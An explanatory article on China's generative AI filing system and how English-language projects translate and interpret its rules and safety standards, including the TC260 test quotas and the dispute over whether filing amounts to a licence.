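# English translations and tracking of China's generative AI filing documents

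## The filing system and the projects that put it into English

China requires companies that offer generative AI to the public, such as chatbots and image generators, to assess the security of each service and file it with the government. The requirement took its present form on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, receives and approves the filings. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) calls the CAC the clear leader among the Chinese bodies that govern AI and describes control of online content as its core competence. A separate body, the national technical committee on cybersecurity standards (TC260), writes the safety requirements that companies work through when they prepare a filing.

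The government issues these rules in Chinese, and most English-speaking readers know them through unofficial translations by a few small projects: China Law Translate, a volunteer website; DigiChina, a project at Stanford University; the translation programme at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET); and ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. These projects depended on what the Chinese authorities chose to publish, and the public rules left out a good part of the filing system.

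### Two filing systems side by side

Algorithm filing came first, beginning in March 2022 with rules for recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which videos, news or products a user sees. Providers must file if their services have "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization", which roughly means that people could use them to spread opinions or organise in numbers. Within ten working days of launch, the provider submits its name, the form of the service, its field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a text for publication. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, infers from this deadline in the 2024 analysis *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that the drafters intended a simple notice after launch rather than permission before it.

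In January 2023 the CAC's rules on deep synthesis extended algorithm filing to services that generate or alter text, images, audio or video, and to the firms that supply the technology behind them. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for the algorithms these services use. One model can therefore appear twice in the filings. Baidu filed its Ernie model as a "service provider" for its consumer app and website, and as "technology support" for the products it sells to other businesses.

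Article 17 of the Interim Measures, the generative AI rules of 2023, repeats the phrase about public opinion and social mobilisation, calls for a security assessment, and refers providers back to the algorithm filing procedure of 2022. The rules changed little on paper, but in practice the CAC built a second, much more demanding procedure, generative AI filing, and ran it alongside the first. Bit Wise pieced this together from Chinese legal commentary and interviews held between April and June 2024 with lawyers who had guided companies through the process.

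By these accounts, algorithm filing is largely a formality. For generative AI filing, the company submits a thick dossier and opens test accounts so that the authorities can question the model before launch. If the answers don't satisfy them, the company fine-tunes the model and tries again, sometimes several times. No official document describes the tests, but the insiders all expected them to focus on content security, meaning what the model will and will not write.

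The sources also contradicted each other on whether the company or the CAC started the process, and on whether the CAC's provincial offices ran their own tests or merely forwarded papers to Beijing. It was also unclear which services count as public-facing, and some products intended only for business customers may have fallen under the rule. The system looks simpler in a more recent account by lawyers. *Cybersecurity 2026*, by Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Fangda Partners, describes a "dual filing" requirement under which a generative AI product needs an algorithm filing with the central CAC and a generative AI filing with the provincial one, while a product with no generative function needs only the algorithm filing.

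In 2024 the regulators did not use a separate name for the second procedure. The only visible hint that it was separate was that the CAC announced its results somewhere other than the algorithm registry's website. "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later," one lawyer told Bit Wise. An English reader therefore could not have learnt from even a flawless translation of the Interim Measures that generative AI filing was a separate procedure.

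### What the public can read, and what it cannot

Anyone who reads Chinese can consult the rules, the CAC's drafts for comment, and most of the standards. The CAC also publishes a limited version of each successful algorithm filing. For generative AI, provincial offices announce newly filed services on their WeChat accounts, and the central CAC occasionally gathers the announcements into a national list. When Bit Wise wrote, the CAC had updated that list only twice, in April and August 2024.

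The companies' dossiers stay with the regulator. Their attachments include:

- a report on the company's own security assessment
- the service agreement for the model
- the rules given to the people who label training data
- a list of blocked keywords
- a set of test questions

Official technical guidelines specify what several of these attachments should contain. A translator can therefore translate the template, but not what any particular company wrote in it. No official release contains the keyword lists and test questions, which would show most directly what a Chinese chatbot must refuse to discuss.

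The CAC announces only successful applications, so unsuccessful ones are missing too. One of the lawyers doubted that "unsuccessful" was even the right word, since a company that does not pass adjusts its model and applies again, and some may repeat this for a long time. Little can therefore be concluded from a model's absence from the list. The Chinese technology outlet 36kr counted 305 models in May 2024, of which about 45 percent had completed filing. But academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to open them to the public.

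China issued a final standard on the safety of training data in April 2025. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* translates a draft of that standard because the translators had not seen a full public text of the final version when the translation was published.

### "Filing", "registration" and "record-filing"

The system's central term is 备案 (bei'an), which means placing something on record with an authority. The term leaves open whether the authority merely receives the papers or must be satisfied with them before anything can launch. No everyday English word is open in the same way. "Filing" emphasises handing something in, while "registration" suggests that an official has accepted the applicant and entered it in a register. "Record-filing" is closer to the Chinese, but few English speakers would otherwise use the phrase.

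Writers translate the term differently, sometimes within a single text. DigiChina's translation of the 2023 draft uses "algorithm filing". Sheehan uses "algorithm registry" and adds that the Chinese literally means "algorithm filing system". Bit Wise uses "filing" when quoting Article 17 but then mostly uses "registration". The choice matters somewhat to the dispute over whether filing amounts to a licence, because "registration" can suggest either an entry in a list or an official approval.

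China also has a lighter procedure, 登记 (dengji), for applications that call a model someone else has already filed, and it too is translated as "registration". MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 446 services completed national "record filing" in 2025, while local regulators "registered" another 330 applications. Bit Wise uses "registration" for the demanding national procedure, whereas MLex uses it for the lighter local one, so a reader who assumes the word means the same thing in both will confuse the two procedures. Using "filing" only for bei'an and "registration" only for dengji avoids this confusion.

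### How the translators work

Jeremy Daum, a researcher at Yale Law School's China centre, started China Law Translate in 2013, a year of very long legal texts. The revised Criminal Procedure Law had 290 articles, and the accompanying documents from the courts, prosecutors and police added more than 1,600. Daum explained in China Law & Policy's *Do We Still Need to Translate China’s Laws?* (2015) that people who needed these texts in English kept translating the same passages and rarely shared the results. He wanted the site to let people contribute a little at a time, with software to make the work easier. He also wanted a forum for debating accuracy, so that legal terms specific to China could gain standard English equivalents.

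The software splits each document into single sentences. Any reader can open a translation panel, click on a sentence and rewrite it, and every later visitor sees the new wording. The site logs each change so that an editor can undo vandalism. Untranslated sentences stay in Chinese. The Living Library's *China Law Translate* includes the site's early description of itself, in which the pieces arrive "in any order or no order at all" until they make up a whole law.

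It is unclear how well this protects accuracy. When asked how he guaranteed it, Daum answered, "Oh, hah, I don't", and pointed out that readers could correct any mistakes they saw. But he estimated that only about 1 percent of visitors had ever opened the translation panel, let alone changed anything. Most contributors also preferred not to log in, so readers cannot judge a passage by who translated it. In 2015, at least, the site's quality must have depended much more on Daum and a few regular contributors than on the crowd.

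Daum was still a contributing editor in March 2025, when The Wire China described the site as hosting open-source translations and analysis. The site has kept up with AI rules since then, translating the draft measures on human-like AI services that the CAC released on 27 December 2025.

DigiChina relies on named people and says it has published since 2017. Its editor in chief, Graham Webster, recounts in Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance* that specialists at several think tanks, consultancies and universities began it informally, and later found a home for it at the think tank New America and then at Stanford. By then more than 40 people had contributed, and a Ford Foundation grant was paying for two years of work.

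A good example is DigiChina's translation of the Draft Measures, the generative AI rules that the CAC put out for comment on 11 April 2023. *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023) lists four translators in random order, with Webster as editor. Square brackets mark words that the translators added, such as "[mainland]" before "territory". The full Chinese text appears below the English, with links to the source and an archived copy, so a reader who knows Chinese can check any article. DigiChina sent the translation to newsletter subscribers on 12 April, the day after the draft came out. The editing included a comparison with China Law Translate's version. That probably caught errors, but it also means that the two translations are not fully independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that both are accurate.

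Since then DigiChina has leaned towards analysis. In May 2025 it gathered eight specialists to comment on Xi Jinping's remarks to the Politburo about AI, and in December its front page featured a brief on Chinese models with downloadable weights. It still works on terminology. DigiChina's *How China talks about ‘agentic AI’* (2025) sorts the Chinese words for AI agents into those built on 代理 (daili), a proxy who acts for someone else, and those that stress the system's autonomy, such as 智能体 (zhinengti), "intelligent entity". According to the entry, agents that count as generative AI already fall under the existing rules. In March 2026 DigiChina published an expert forum, *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan*.

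CSET works more like a translation bureau. Its translation manager, Ben Murphy, previously spent fourteen years at the Central Intelligence Agency, where his jobs included linguist, analyst and editor, according to his CSET staff page, *Ben Murphy*. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) is a translation of the national standard GB/T 45654-2025. According to its cover page, an outside company, Etcetera Language Group, translated the text and Murphy edited it. The page also links to the Chinese original and to an archived copy, which readers can use if the official site moves or deletes the file.

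Footnotes explain translation choices that a reader could not otherwise see. For example, the translation renders 境外 (jingwai) as "foreign", and a note warns that the word literally means outside the borders of mainland China and so includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. Without the note, an English reader would misunderstand which training data the clause on "foreign" data covers. CSET also begins a translation with its own short assessment. In this one, it doubts that China can enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition among the country's AI companies.

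TC260 uploaded the standard on 30 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. CSET's translation is dated 28 May 2026, so for almost seven months CSET's readers could consult only an earlier draft of a standard already in force. CSET's translation programme is active, and its work extends well beyond filing. It has also translated the State Council's 2025 plan for spreading AI through the economy, as *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, and a policy on AI in manufacturing. The field is small, and the people in it read each other's work. In a note to the manufacturing policy, CSET refers readers to a DigiChina entry for the term 网络强国, "cyber powerhouse", and Murphy contributed to DigiChina's March 2026 forum.

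ChinAI mostly translates articles by Chinese journalists, researchers and industry insiders rather than filing documents. Ding, who teaches at George Washington University, summarises one piece in each feature issue and links to a fuller English version in a public Google Doc, where readers can comment. ChinAI (2025) labels these as informal translations and credits the original authors. All readers get the same content, and those who can afford it pay to support the work. Ding's archive shows nearly weekly issues up to number 361, at the start of June 2026, including one from March 2026 on a Chinese government think tank's AI safety evaluations.

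### What commentary adds to a translated rule

The December 2025 draft measures on human-like AI, which cover companion chatbots, show the difference between the two kinds of translation. China Law Translate translated the measures themselves, while issue 341 of the ChinAI newsletter, *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, translated a reaction to them by Chen He, who manages data compliance at a large Chinese securities firm.

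Article 15 of the draft barred providers from training models on users' interaction data without the users' "separate consent". Chen He's commentary explains why companies would object to this clause, which looks like routine privacy language in English. The existing safety standard lets them use such data by default, provided that users can reach the opt-out switch within four clicks. Separate consent would require companies to ask first. Chen He included a screenshot of the settings in ByteDance's chatbot Doubao and asked readers whether they would agree if the request popped up as they opened the app. Good training data is already scarce, so the companies stood to lose a valuable source of it. Chen He expected them to protest together and the final version to differ significantly from the draft, as had happened with the Interim Measures.

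Ding took this as evidence against the common assumption that Chinese firms cannot resist their government. The draft also required training data to reflect "core socialist values". Ding predicted that the regulators would weaken this requirement, because such scrutiny of training data would be very hard to enforce.

The final measures came out on 10 April 2026, and Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) soon provided an English text. According to Ding, the blog is written by an analyst at a large Chinese technology company. Chen He was right about the consent rule, which is now in Article 16 and covers only interaction data that counts as sensitive personal information. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives the same interpretation. Ding's forecast was less accurate,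 since Article 11 still requires training data to comply with core socialist values. The narrower consent rule is consistent with companies having pushed back, but the published texts do not show who persuaded the regulators, and one compliance manager at a securities firm is a very small sample of the industry.

The final measures also extend algorithm filing. Article 26 requires providers of companion services to complete algorithm filing and the authorities to verify the filing materials every year. Article 25 requires app stores to check a service's filing status.

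## The 2023 Measures in English and the dispute over whether filing is a licence

The CAC published the Draft Measures on 11 April 2023, took comments until 10 May and issued the final text, the Interim Measures, in July. China Law Translate and DigiChina had each translated the draft into English by 12 April, and specialists soon used the translations to predict how the rules would affect China's AI companies. Most of these predictions concerned wording that the regulators later changed. The final wording gave little indication of what a company had to do before launching a chatbot, and commentators came to disagree about whether filing amounts to a licence.

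### The translations

*China's New AI Regulations* (Zhang, 2023), published in ChinaTalk three days after the draft came out, quotes several clauses from China Law Translate's translation. These clauses differ from the DigiChina translation by Huang and colleagues mostly in single words, though some of the differences are important.

Article 4 of the draft bans 颠覆国家政权 (dianfu guojia zhengquan), which DigiChina translates as "subversion of state power" and China Law Translate as "subversion of national sovereignty". DigiChina's version is closer, because 政权 means political power or the regime that holds it, and Chinese has a separate word for sovereignty. China Law Translate also wrote that content must not "incite" subversion. In the Chinese, "incite" applies only to separatism, so subversive content is banned whether or not it incites anyone. A reader of China Law Translate's version could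 therefore have thought the draft slightly milder than it was.

Article 7 required companies to ensure the 真实性 (zhenshixing) of their training data. China Law Translate renders the term as "truth" and DigiChina as "veracity". Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium used "authenticity" in The China Project's podcast episode *China's draft regulations on generative AI, with Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum* (2023). Daum illustrated the difference between truth and authenticity with an old painting of a unicorn. Its content is false, since unicorns don't exist, but a faithful copy is accurate. An authenticity rule would allow the picture in a training set, but a truth rule seems to exclude it, along with most fiction. Neither speaker knew of a legal definition that would settle the matter.

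DigiChina's translation may have created a problem in Article 2. It applies the draft to "the research, development, and use of products with generative AI functions" and, after a comma, to the provision of services to the public. In DigiChina's specialist forum *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, Helen Toner, who worked at CSET and had helped translate the text, found this puzzling because it would be unusual to hold researchers to such standards and the later articles all addressed providers of products and services. The Chinese sentence reads more naturally as a single condition, covering those who develop or use generative AI products and serve the public with them, but the English "and to" splits that condition in two.

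Much of the English commentary on the final text relies on one translation, China Law Translate's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). It is dated 13 July, the day the CAC released the measures, according to the US Air Force's Air University. Sun and Zeng quote whole articles from it in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, and Bit Wise uses its wording of Article 17. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces all of it in the entry *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

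An error in that translation can therefore spread widely. Article 19 requires companies under inspection to explain their training data, and in AGORA's copy the list of required details begins "sources, models, types". Sun and Zeng have source, scale and types. The matching list in the Chinese draft has 规模 (guimo), "scale", so "models" is probably a mistake.

### Training data and accuracy

Toner identified the data rules as one of two important new elements in the draft. The deep synthesis rules, in force for only three months, had barely touched on training data. The draft would require companies to ensure that their data was true, accurate, objective and diverse, and that it did not infringe intellectual property rights. Toner thought this might push Chinese teams to build better filtering tools, which could eventually become an advantage. But she thought they would more likely "struggle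 to assemble the enormous datasets" needed to keep up with foreign competitors.

Schaefer agreed, and doubted that anyone could legally train a model on the open internet under such a rule. She expected companies to tell the CAC that the clause would ruin them, and suggested comparing the draft with the final version to see what they had complained about.

The CAC softened the clause. The final Article 7 requires providers to "employ effective measures to increase the quality of training data" and its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity. Sun and Zeng describe this as a change from a duty to achieve a result to a duty to make an effort. They say that comments from legal experts and from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime "appear" to have influenced several of the revisions. The comments and the softer wording are consistent with Schaefer's forecast of pushback.

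Toner's forecast is harder to judge, since the rule she was writing about never took effect. In late 2026, the best Chinese models trailed the strongest American ones by some months but led among models whose weights anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at the top of that group on one independent index. So the softened duty did not stop Chinese companies from building competitive models. It is unknown whether the original duty would have done so, and much would have depended on enforcement. The remaining gap is weak evidence for Toner's view, because American limits on chip exports could also explain it.

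The copyright clause changed less. Daum had called it circular because it barred data that infringes copyright without settling whether training on a copyrighted work is infringement. Toner had also found the clause opaque, and both were right. The final version tells providers not to infringe other people's intellectual property rights, which still doesn't answer the question. Covington's *China GenAI Litigation Update* (2026) lists it among the three leading copyright issues that generative AI has raised in China.

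The draft also required a model's output to be "true and accurate". Kimball Chen, a student editor at DigiChina, objected that language models learn patterns in text and have no inherent understanding of what is true. It was also unclear whether an incomplete answer would count as true. Chen warned that the clause would impose a considerable burden if it passed unrevised. The final Article 4 instead asks for effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable. However, AGORA's machine-generated summary, which no editor has yet reviewed, states that providers must "ensure content accuracy", which is close to the rule the CAC abandoned.

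The Measures still ban "fake and harmful information," in China Law Translate's wording. The phrase could cover information that is either fake or harmful, or only information that is both. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* reads it the second way, which would not ban a chatbot's harmless mistakes.

Commentators also disagreed about the draft's three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced forbidden content. Zhang read it as a grace period that would save the CAC from shutting down too many products. The China Project considered it a burden, especially for open-source developers, because companies would have to retrain outside their normal development cycles and keep fixing old models. Both readings are reasonable, since the draft also required filtering and the three months applied to the retraining. The final version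 drops the deadline and says companies must promptly stop generating the content, correct the problem by means such as retraining, and report it to the authorities.

The CAC also dropped the draft's fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, but penalties under other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, still apply.

### Who the rules cover, and who enforces them

Article 2 of the final measures resolved Toner's question about research by excluding companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

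Yan Luo and Xuezi Dan, lawyers at Covington & Burling, had asked in the forum whether "the public" means consumers, which would exempt services sold to businesses. Sun and Zeng thought the new wording only partly answered this. They pointed to an expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account that favoured excluding internal use and supply between organisations. But industry insiders gave Bit Wise examples of the rules being applied more broadly, and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, a guide for companies, warns that "public" has "a very wide interpretation". A company relying on the English text alone could easily have concluded that it was exempt when the regulator disagreed.

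Schaefer had expected the strict data rule to steer companies towards narrow business products, at least at first. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University expected something similar, but because China's industrial policy favoured building AI into existing products, such as cars and toasters, which people don't usually ask about politics. But by 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the measures took effect, eleven companies had reportedly received approval to offer generative AI to the public. Business products may well have grown too, but the rules did not keep public chatbots off the market.

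Toner also wondered whether the CAC would keep the draft's rule on programmable interfaces, which let other companies build products on a model. The rule made the model's provider responsible for all of its output, including problems caused by a client's choices. It largely survived. The final measures count companies that offer such interfaces as providers, and Article 9 makes providers responsible as "producers of online information content". Sun and Zeng trace that term to the CAC's 2019 rules on online content, whereas the draft had used a new, undefined term. They doubt that it fits well, because a user's prompt, not the provider, triggers each piece of content. Providers must now also sign service agreements with their users, but cannot use these agreements to pass on all liability.

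Article 17 of the draft required companies to provide information about training data that could affect users' "trust or choices", but did not say who would receive it. Caroline Meinhardt, another contributor to the forum, assumed that users would. In the final version, the information goes to officials carrying out inspections, who must keep commercial secrets confidential, and the public has no right to see it.

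The CAC had issued the draft alone, but six other agencies joined it for the final version, including the science ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy. Sun and Zeng concluded that the CAC would play a less prominent role, and The China Project expected the science ministry to counterbalance the CAC's focus on security and information control. The added agencies may have helped soften the text, but they do not seem to have gained much say over filing. Bit Wise found in 2024 that the CAC alone was responsible for enforcing it.

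### One application at a time

Sheehan's contribution to the forum has held up best. He asked why the CAC needed new rules when the deep synthesis rules already covered text, images, audio and video. The new draft described the technology slightly differently and replaced "virtual scenes" with "code" in the list of outputs, but its scope was otherwise almost the same. He answered that the CAC had written the earlier rules with deepfakes in mind, and then ChatGPT arrived. China regulated one application at a time, unlike the European Union with its single AI Act, so each new product could require new rules. But regulators could write them quickly because they could reuse tools such as algorithm filing.

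Daum had a similar view. On The China Project's podcast, he called the draft a "band aid" and warned foreign readers against treating it as a grand plan. He said censorship was one of several purposes, alongside preventing discrimination and protecting privacy and intellectual property. The government was applying its existing rules on data and speech to a new technology, as it had done with livestreaming and online comments.

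The rules on human-like AI that the CAC and four other agencies issued in April 2026 also use algorithm filing. The University of Cologne's blog describes them as the first national rules anywhere devoted to such services.

### Registration or licence

The dispute over licensing begins with the verb 申报 (shenbao) in draft Article 6, which can mean either "submit" or "apply for". In DigiChina's translation, "a security assessment must be submitted" to the CAC before a company offers its product to the public. Ye (2023), in *China proposes measures to manage generative AI services*, reported it the same way for Reuters. Luo and Dan wrote that a provider "must apply to the CAC for a security assessment". A company that submits an assessment has judged its own product and sends in the result, while a company that applies for one is asking the regulator to judge.

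The final Article 17 uses neither version. It requires companies to "carry out" the assessment and complete the algorithm filing, but it drops the word "before" and no longer names the CAC as the recipient. The duty also applies only to services with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilisation, whereas the draft covered every service open to the public. Article 23 separately requires providers to obtain administrative permits where other laws call for them, which suggests that the drafters did not think of filing as a permit, and on the text alone it looks like registration.

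Two scholars reached opposite conclusions about how filing works in practice, and Bit Wise quotes both. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that, according to lawyers, many AI firms were "now merely required to register their security assessment filings" with local CAC offices, instead of getting a licence before launch. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan wrote that regulators had begun to treat registration more like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe.

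Sheehan knew this was unusual. Chinese authorities keep registers of construction projects, books and the colours of cars, and most of these registers require only basic details. The government has also long distinguished registration from licensing online, requiring non-commercial websites to register and commercial ones to obtain a licence. Algorithm filing already went somewhat beyond simple registration. A user manual on the CAC's filing website showed that companies had to list the datasets behind an algorithm and declare whether the input data included biometric features. In 2023, the CAC began using its acceptance of generative AI filings as leverage, at first through informal exchanges with companies.

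China regulates generative AI lightly if Angela Zhang is right, but if Sheehan is right, the CAC can decide which models reach the public and could later use that power against dangerous capabilities as well as unwelcome speech.

The study by Bit Wise mostly supports Sheehan, since a simple register would not need test accounts or repeated rounds of adjustment before launch. Some of the lawyers said that the CAC had outsourced the testing to other organisations, which the study does not identify. The five attachments also suggest more than registration, because they include a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions, which help someone judge how a model behaves but are more than the name and description a register needs. The keyword list also counts against Paul Triolo's forecast in DigiChina's forum that keyword censorship would not work with generative AI, since such censorship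 evidently survived as one layer of control among others. Contact with the CAC seems to continue after launch, much as it does for ordinary online platforms.

The study also suggests how practice came to go beyond the text of the Measures. In the summer of 2023 some lawyers called the new procedure "security assessment 2.0", because the authorities had fallen back on a 2018 assessment for new technologies and applications, which draft Article 6 mentioned and which also involved the police. This arrangement was temporary, and generative AI filing under the CAC replaced it.

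This evidence has limits. The study does not give the number of lawyers interviewed, and its sources disagreed on some details. The lawyers also said that the procedure kept changing, so one company's experience might not match another's a few months later. Sheehan commented on a draft of the study, so it is a less independent check on his view. Still, the lawyers agreed on the central point, that the authorities test public-facing models and can keep them offline. The law firm Haldanes also described two separate filing tracks in 2024.

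Angela Zhang's account may be correct but apply to a different group of companies. Her words "now" and "many" imply that the CAC had once required more and still required it of some companies. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC could not keep up with the volume of filings and was considering keeping the full procedure for high-risk models. The CAC had relaxed its reviews of data exports in spring 2024 for similar reasons. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to "optimize the filing process for large models" and reduce companies' costs.

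More recent accounts show some companies using a lighter route. MLex counted hundreds of applications that went through local registration in 2025, and Angela Zhang's description is about right for the companies behind them. A company that offers its own model to the public still faces the dual filing requirement that Yin and colleagues describe. Even if no Chinese rule calls filing a licence, it still works much like one for such a company.

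## Translating the TC260 safety standards, 2023 to 2026

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment but does not specify what a company must assess. TC260 set this out in a list of safety requirements, which went through four versions between October 2023 and April 2025. Under TC260-003, the February 2024 version, a company filing a service should assess it against the list and submit a report. The final version, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, lists filing and registration among the work it supports.

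The standard turns the five points in Article 4 of the Interim Measures into five classes of risk, in the same order, and attaches numbers to them. In the China Law Translate text that AGORA reproduces, the points cover core socialist values, discrimination, commercial ethics, the rights of other people, and the accuracy and reliability of output.

### Four versions and four translations

| Chinese text | Published | English translation | Delay |
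|---|---|---|---|
| Draft technical document | 11 October 2023 | CSET, 8 November 2023 | 28 days |
| TC260-003 | 29 February 2024 | CSET, 4 April 2024 | 35 days |
| Draft national standard | 17 May 2024 | CSET, 5 December 2024 | 202 days |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | 30 June 2025 (online) | CSET, 28 May 2026 | 332 days |

The slowdown is only partly due to length. The final standard is 44 pages long in English, but the draft that took 202 days is about as long as TC260-003, which took 35 days.

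TC260 caused part of the last delay. The Chinese authorities issued the standard on 25 April 2025, but the text went online 66 days later. CSET's December 2025 overview, *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, calls such delays a step backward in transparency. The remaining 332 days came after publication. In the meantime, CSET's readers relied on the May 2024 draft, which had nearly all the numbers right but contained some clauses that no longer applied.

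### What a company has to test

The final standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", from inciting subversion of state power to spreading false and harmful information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven harm other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, apply to sensitive uses such as medical information and psychological counselling.

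Testing begins before training, when the company takes a random sample from each data source it wants to use, which may be a website's domain, a supplier or an open-source dataset. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not collect from that source. It checks again after collection, with the same limit. "Illegal and unhealthy" content covers the first 29 risks, which include copyright infringement as well as political content.

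The company then filters the collected data using keywords, classification models (software that sorts content into categories) and manual checks. Afterwards, people inspect at least 4,000 random items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be clean. Software inspects at least 10 percent of the data, and 98 percent must be clean. A website with 4 percent bad pages would pass the source check, but a dataset built from such websites would fail the software check unless the company cleaned it first.

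The keyword list needs at least 10,000 entries, including 200 for each of the eight "core socialist values" risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination. These quotas add up to 2,500, so the company decides what the other 7,500 cover. The company should update the list every week.

To test the model's answers, the company writes at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each of the first 17 and at least 20 for each of the rest. It also writes two banks of at least 500 questions each to test refusals. The model should refuse the questions in the first bank, which covers the "core socialist values" and discrimination risks, and answer those in the second, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". The second bank makes it harder for a company to pass by making its model refuse everything political.

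As an exception, makers of specialised models may leave irrelevant subjects out of the second bank, but must then add those subjects to the first. A cooking assistant, for example, might have to refuse questions about Chinese history.

### A sampled test, worked through

Suppose a company has written 2,000 questions for testing its model's answers, the minimum required. It puts a random 1,000 of them to the model and has people read the answers. They find that 84 answers each contain at least one of the 31 risks. The "qualified rate" is the share of answers with none of these risks, here 916 out of 1,000, or 91.6 percent. The model passes because the minimum rate is 90 percent.

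The company then draws another 1,000 questions and has software check the answers. The software flags 104, which gives a pass rate of 89.6 percent. The model fails, even though the two rates average 90.6 percent, because it must pass both checks.

To test refusals, the company draws 300 questions from a bank of questions the model should refuse and 300 from a bank it should answer. The model must refuse at least 285 (95 percent) of the first set and may refuse at most 15 (5 percent) of the second.

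The 90 percent floor applies to model-generated content, which the standard defines as raw output before any further processing, and the test questions are written to provoke bad answers. A company can still block an answer before it reaches the user, so the floor does not mean that users may see one bad answer in ten.

The test also has a weakness. Because of the quotas, a company could pass its own assessment with a model that always failed on one of the most sensitive subjects. If only 50 of the 2,000 questions concern subversion, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them, and a model that got all 25 wrong and everything else right would score 97.5 percent. It could also pass the refusal test. If a risk has the minimum of 20 questions out of 500, a sample of 300 will contain about 12 of them, and the model is allowed to miss 15. The regulators would probably notice, since they question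 models themselves before launch.

### What changed between 2024 and 2025

TC260 kept all of these figures from TC260-003, most of which go back to the October 2023 draft, but changed how binding some of them are. In CSET's translation of TC260-003, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and failing a recommendation does not affect the overall result. GB/T 45654-2025 moves many of the figures into an appendix marked "for reference".

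| Figure | TC260-003 | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5 percent bad content per data source | Required | Required in main text |
| At least 96 and 98 percent clean training data | Required | Reference appendix |
| At least 10,000 keywords | Recommended | Reference appendix |
| At least 2,000 test questions | Recommended | Reference appendix |
| At least 90 percent clean answers | Required | Required in main text |
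| Refusal rates of 95 and 5 percent | Required | Reference appendix |

The May 2024 draft had also moved the 90 percent floor into the appendix, but the final version restored it to the main text. Even the main text is formally voluntary, because the "T" in "GB/T" marks a recommended national standard. The voluntary status matters less if the CAC expects companies to meet the standard when they file.

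Several clauses of TC260-003 disappeared, including one directing companies to watch for long-term risks, such as AI that could deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and AI that people could use to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The clause had no test or threshold, so removing it changed little in the assessment. The removal is also weak evidence that Chinese officials had lost interest in these risks, since they could address them in other documents.

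TC260 also dropped a rule that anyone building a service on another company's model had to use one already on file. The May 2024 draft still required companies to assess whether their chip supply was secure, but the final standard does not. TC260-003 had set the limit for suspending users at three forbidden inputs in a row or five in a day. Companies now set and announce their own limits.

Other parts became stricter or more detailed. Companies must check their models for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), and new rules cover models that run on a user's own device. Under TC260-003, a company that failed a requirement could explain why and show that another measure worked equally well. The 2025 appendix instead sets out an inspection method and an expected result for each item, and a company that misses a compulsory result does not comply.

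One apparent change is probably a translation error. In the main text of CSET's translation, a company that trains on personal information must obtain consent "and comply with other circumstances" set out in law. In the appendix, an inspector checks for consent "or" those other circumstances. The Interim Measures also use "or", as does CSET's translation of the October 2023 draft. The "or" lets a company rely on another legal ground instead of consent, which is much easier when the data includes millions of web pages. CSET's summary of the final standard mentions procedures to exclude personal information unless the developer has "explicit permission", which fits the stricter reading that consent is always required.

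### The training-data standard

A companion standard, GB/T 45652-2025, deals only with training data. TC260 posted the draft, State Administration for Market Regulation's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), on 3 April 2024. CSET's translation of the draft is dated 7 November 2025, about 19 months later and six days after the final version took effect. As late as December, CSET had not seen a public copy of the final text.

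In May 2025, the news service MLex hosted the full Chinese text of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) as an attachment. If MLex's subscribers were the only ones who knew of this copy, CSET may still have been right that no public copy was available.

The draft sets no limit on bad content in a single source, while the final version sets the same 5 percent limit as GB/T 45654-2025. The final version also raises the minimum sample for some checks from 100 items to 1,000. It adds measures against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material to corrupt a model, and requires companies that train on AI-generated text to check it for false information.

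Another new rule requires each source to supply at least 1 percent of the data of its type, such as text in one language. Read literally, this allows no more than 100 sources per type. If every website counted as a separate source, nobody could train on a normal web crawl, so "source" presumably means something broader than a single website.

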